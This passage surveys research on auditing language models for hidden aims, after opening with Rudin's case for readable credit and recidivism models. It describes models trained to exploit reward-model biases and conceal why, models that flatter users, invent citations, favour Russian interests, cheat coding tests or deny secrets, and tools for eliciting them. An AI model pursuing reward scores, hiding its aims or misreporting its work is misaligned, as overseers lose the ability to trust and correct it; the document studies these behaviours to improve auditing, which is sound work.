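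Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret formula that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and reported that race mattered even after they accounted for age and criminal record. Rudin replied that the simple model probably handled age wrongly, so it might not reflect how COMPAS calculates its scores. Her objection leaves open whether COMPAS treats people fairly, which is hard to settle with an approximate copy.

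Rudin doubts that readable models are generally less accurate than black boxes when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. Critics usually object that they are, and that a lender's mistakes also harm people. But many different models often predict this kind of data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be readable. Rudin's group found a model with three short rules, using only age, sex and earlier offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. For a 2018 competition on home-equity credit, which asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, the group submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

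The tree experiments support both sides. In the fraud test, the readable model lost almost no accuracy. Biehler and colleagues also tried Connect Four, where the network reached 81.5% and their best tree 74.7%, even though the position of each piece is meaningful information. The drop on letters was larger, from 95.9% to 81%. But trees are only one kind of readable model, and Rudin's credit model was a different kind that adds up points.

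A poor result can also come from the training method, since finding the best tree is a hard computational problem. Biehler and colleagues suggest that simple models can sometimes do better than their usual training allows, as Ba and Caruana had found for shallow networks. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that extracts a tree from a network faster than the best known methods can learn one from data or from the network's answers. The algorithm is faster because it also uses the network's internal structure, and it relies on the assumption that the network's activations encode the tree's paths in a simple, linear way. A better algorithm won't help if no small tree comes close to what the network computes.

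For credit scoring, the evidence favours trying a readable model first, with a network as its teacher if that helps. A lender can measure how much accuracy the readable model loses on its own data before deciding whether it needs the network. If it keeps the network, explaining a decision with a counterfactual checked by rerunning the network is safer than giving reasons taken from a copy of it, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure the lender actually applied.

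## Audits of language models with a planted hidden aim

An audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has undesired behaviour or aims. An auditor's task is harder than that of a lender checking the explanation of a refused loan. The lender can change one applicant's data and run the network again, but the auditor isn't told which inputs to change or what behaviour to look for. To test how well audits work, researchers train language models to have a hidden aim or habit, then ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it. These deliberately flawed models are called model organisms, after the animals biologists use in experiments.

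### What behavioural tests leave open

Safety testing mostly consists of giving a model many prompts and checking whether it ever behaves badly. Such tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000 and its developer runs 10,000 tests. The chance that no test reveals the problem is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. If the released model then has a million conversations a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day. Tests are even less likely to reveal the behaviour if it depends on circumstances that the developer didn't think of testing.

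Different aims can produce the same good behaviour, and more tests of behaviour don't solve this problem. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims for high scores will give the same answers wherever helpful answers score highly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compare developers to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him, and two of them understood the test and flattered him. A model that has learned how people grade it could pass their tests in a similar way, so Marks and colleagues propose investigating the aims behind its behaviour.

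### A model trained to please reward models

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate people's ratings of answers, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

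1. They trained it on made-up blog posts, academic papers and other documents that described the 52 biases as real. This gave the model the information but didn't make it exploit the biases.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. They trained it not to admit why it behaved this way, because it otherwise readily explained that it wanted a high score.

The finished model also exploited the five biases left out of the second step and new ones the researchers described to it during testing. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models favour them. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had learned a general aim, to do whatever it believes reward models prefer, and not just 47 separate habits.

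### Four teams look for the aim

The researchers who trained the model kept its aim secret from four auditing teams. The teams had different levels of access to the model. Three could search a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth received no training data. After a period of open investigation, every team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

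Three teams gave the correct explanation and found the biases. The team without training data failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of documents about reward models, because they could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

On the fastest team, one researcher found the hidden aim in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into features. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features and found one that responds to text about reward model biases. This seemed to show that the autoencoder could extract hidden knowledge from the model. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, worked equally well.

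The autoencoder did better when the starting point was a recipe with unwanted chocolate. A search for similar text found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward model biases. The researchers could also switch these features on and off to show that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate, which a search of the data can't show.

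Other teams got information by questioning the model in unusual ways. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the start of a private note for it to complete, its completions sometimes showed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. It also revealed information when made to write the user's side of a conversation, a role in which it had not been trained to keep secrets.

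The game involved only one model and four teams, so it can't establish which methods are best. The model was also unusually easy to investigate because documents in its training data stated the cause of its behaviour. When Sam Marks and colleagues had it write from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its texts revealed something about the biases. Marks estimates that the rate would have been close to zero if they had mixed the documents into the model's original training data. An aim that arises in ordinary training may have no such documents to explain it. If a preference were passed on through lists of numbers, for example, auditors couldn't find it by reading the lists.

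### An automated investigator and 56 models

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced AI agents that can repeat the same investigation many times, so researchers can measure how much a particular tool helps. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, applied this idea to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

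All 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on 40,000 documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with only examples of answers that reveal nothing or with a method called KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

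The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each configuration and counted a run as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was correct.

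| What the investigator could use in addition to chat | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuations of raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Messages written by the model as the user, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Answers whose opening words the investigator chooses, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
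| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9 |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best configurations are black-box tools, which don't use the model's weights or activations. In each, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator reads all the results. Without these generated prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

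How the models were trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training. The best tool reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. The tool works by having models continue raw text, which resembles training on documents, so its high overall rank partly reflects the choice of models.

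White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by more than three points on both groups with KTO training. They helped more in some individual cases. One model trained on documents opposes AI regulation, and audits exposed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the black-box tools with generated prompts reached 15.

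### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigation. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often used its tools poorly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask for continuations of raw text, it never did. When it could choose the opening words of an answer, it often picked words that the model would probably have written anyway. Generated prompts helped because the investigator didn't have to come up with these inputs itself.

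Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The effect of the summaries depended on the behaviour. They raised the number of runs in which the investigator found a habit of deferring to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number in which it found a strong concern for animals from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty was worse, because it made models report faults they didn't have.

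The investigator could see the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A person who already knows the answer can easily recognise such a feature as evidence, so tests of a tool on its own can overstate how useful it is.

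Haiku 4.5 is a small model by 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use tools better. The gap therefore depends partly on the investigator's ability. It still matters for opacity, because an accurate description of a model's internals doesn't help an auditor who can't interpret it.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Black-box tools also led in an earlier study with simpler secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models that use a piece of information but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third answers questions as if the user were a particular gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from the output of various techniques.

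The most effective techniques gave the model the beginning of an answer and let it continue. Two white-box techniques, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, also improved the guesses consistently, but by less. The logit lens applies the model's output weights to its middle-layer activations to show which words they favour. In one example, the model's output denied any knowledge of the user's gender while its activations strongly favoured words for women.

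Looking inside the models may still be useful despite these results, because the models hid their secrets only to a limited extent. Cywiński and colleagues had trained them to refuse direct questions, which is a different task from continuing a half-written answer. A white-box tool can add less when there are more ways to get a model to reveal its secret. To measure the tool's value, researchers have to control what the model reveals when questioned.

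### When questioning doesn't work

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with this control. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, which was a decision tree using one to four listed facts. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car by checking two of ten listed facts. A third of the models were trained to explain their true rule, a third were trained to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third were not trained to give explanations.

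An auditing agent saw a model's answers for ten cases and had to predict its answers for 90 others. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve such predictions. Let D be the ten cases with their answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the best accuracy that any method could achieve with the given information, then

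0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation and the ten cases already determine the answer, I is zero and no tool can help, however accurately it describes the model. If I is 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms), the tool can add at most five percentage points.

The table gives the percentage of new answers that the agent predicted correctly, depending on what it received besides the ten cases.

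| Additional information | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for an explanation works best when its explanation is true. When it gives no explanation or a false one, relevance patching does better. This method is related to the saliency maps used for X-rays, and estimates how much each fact affects the difference between the logits for yes and no. A simpler method based on slopes also helped. The gains were larger when the agent had fewer cases to work from. With three cases instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points.

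The other white-box tools hardly helped, and Zhong and colleagues found out why by examining the scores that each tool gave to the facts. Whether the model's rule used a fact accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2% with the logit lens, where 47% depended on which fact it was. For instance, the logit lens showed that the model had processed information about the car's colour, but not whether colour affected its decision. Similarly, probes can show that an X-ray model encodes race, but not whether race affects its output.

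Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that combines the votes of decision trees consistent with the ten cases. Without access to the model's internals, it reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% on the three groups, close to relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. Still, the result makes the gain from white-box access look smaller, since part of that gain could also have come from better reasoning about the same ten answers.

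### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors have an easier task if they can compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, because they only need to find what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this without looking at activations. They run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for each context x and each possible next token v,

Δ = (logit of v in the fine-tuned model) − (logit of v in the base model)

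At every position, auditors note the tokens whose logits increased most after fine-tuning, then count which tokens appear most often. Fine-tuning a model on documents about baking may raise its logit for "cake" even in text about something else. Suppose the probability of "cake" in a news article rises from one in a million to one in 50,000. The logit has increased by about 3, the natural logarithm of 20, but a person reading the model's output will almost never see the word.

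This method applies dark knowledge to auditing, with people rather than a second network learning from the small probabilities. In a model with many planted biases, one pass over the text found tokens related to about a third of them, without any questions aimed at those biases. An auditor still has to work out what behaviour the tokens point to.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) presents a white-box method that takes the difference between the weight matrices of the audited model and its base model, and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each matrix. On AuditBench, this greatly improved detection of behaviours learned from documents, but detection of those learned from conversations stayed near the baseline. A black-box method that amplifies differences between the models' logits did equally well. It also worked without the base model, using a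 version with a safety prompt as the reference.

A different approach is to train the model a little further and see what it learns easily. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. They fine-tune it on blatant examples while allowing only a fraction p of the trainable numbers to change, then calculate

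R = (score for the behaviour with fraction p) / (score when all of them can change)

The researchers tried this method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. The model showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, although another group had used a large search to find prompts that trigger it. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0 for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from a model without the planted behaviour.

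The Qwen result is notable because nobody planted the behaviour. But the method needs examples of the behaviour, so auditors can use it only to check for behaviours they already suspect. They also have to change the right fraction of the numbers, because the model learns nothing if they change too few and learns any behaviour if they change too many. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

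### How much the planting method matters

The main objection to these experiments is that planting a behaviour may leave traces that ordinary training wouldn't. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tool that finds such traces may look effective but still fail on behaviour that developed gradually over months of training on varied data.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection by planting the same behaviour in different ways. Its 61 models each had one of three harmless quirks: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool could detect the quirk should then come mainly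 from how the model had learned it.

In the most realistic variant, the researchers mixed the quirk into one stage of a model's original training data. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models only 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models. The rate was also low (16.3%) for students that learned the quirk by distillation from one of these models. Teacher and student came from different base models, which ruled out subliminal learning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student's training data look more natural because they consist of a model's ordinary answers rather than texts written to teach a quirk.

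Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how opaque they are to the same tool. This supports the objection, but it doesn't establish how readable natural behaviour is. The models had only about a billion weights, the quirks were harmless, and even the most realistic variant changed just one stage of training. The ranking of training methods also varied from one quirk to another. The best results generally required a reference model, and many real models have no suitable one.

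### Behaviour that nobody planted

A more direct answer to the objection is to test tools on behaviour that arose by itself. The difficulty is that nobody knows its true cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, get round this by testing whether an explanation predicts what the model does when the prompt changes. They built an automated system that works in four steps:

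1. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments, each of which changes the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Another model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

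In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names and ignored the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether white-box tools help predict the results of such experiments. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed change, and estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some runs it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. All these tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour, but here none of them improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, with any of three agents from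 different companies.

The likely reason is that a planted secret often shows up as a concept that is active in the model but unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural mistake, however, is usually something the auditor can already see in the prompt, such as the word "max". The auditor needs to know whether that word caused the mistake. The tools usually showed both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that really mattered.

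This is strong evidence against relying on these three tools to explain natural behaviour, but it has limits. The agent could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment itself. The study therefore didn't test the methods that best establish causes. It also covers only behaviour that a clean change to the prompt can explain. White-box tools might be more useful where no such change exists, for instance in finding out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, but in those cases it is also hard to tell whether the tool is right.

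### What an outside auditor needs

Outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release, as Cywiński and colleagues note. The experiments suggest that this limits auditors less than it seems to, provided the access goes beyond ordinary chat. The best techniques in AuditBench required control over the whole text that the model continues, including the start of its answer and the user's part of the conversation. A developer can allow this without handing over the weights. It can also provide the logits for every token, which Diff Mining requires. Kane and colleagues point out that fine-tuning services could let auditors use their method without seeing the weights.

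Access to the weights allows all of this and also lets an auditor read or change activations. The average gains so far are small, but the access is worth having because the methods based on slopes helped most when a model's explanations were missing or false, and an auditor can't know in advance whether a model will be honest. Changing activations can also show that a feature causes a behaviour, as it did for the chocolate recipes.

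An auditor who receives only a model's weights lacks two of the most useful sources of evidence, the training data and an earlier version of the model to compare it with. In the 2025 game, the only team that failed was the one that couldn't search the training data. Audits also have theoretical limits, since no practical test can guarantee that a large network has no hidden behaviour.

### What developers report from inside their models

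Developers have access to their models that outside auditors lack, and some now report what they find with it. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looked in the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so. The company then suppressed the representations linked to this recognition to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A change can be evidence that recognising a test affects how the model behaves.

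According to Karvonen and colleagues, the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, also used white-box tools to look for unspoken reasoning about how a grader would judge the model and for unexpressed negative emotions. Nobody knows the right answers in these cases, and most of the card's examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is a reason to test the tools on questions with known answers, where they have often failed so far.

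Conclusions about a model's overall risk still depend heavily on its behaviour. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.
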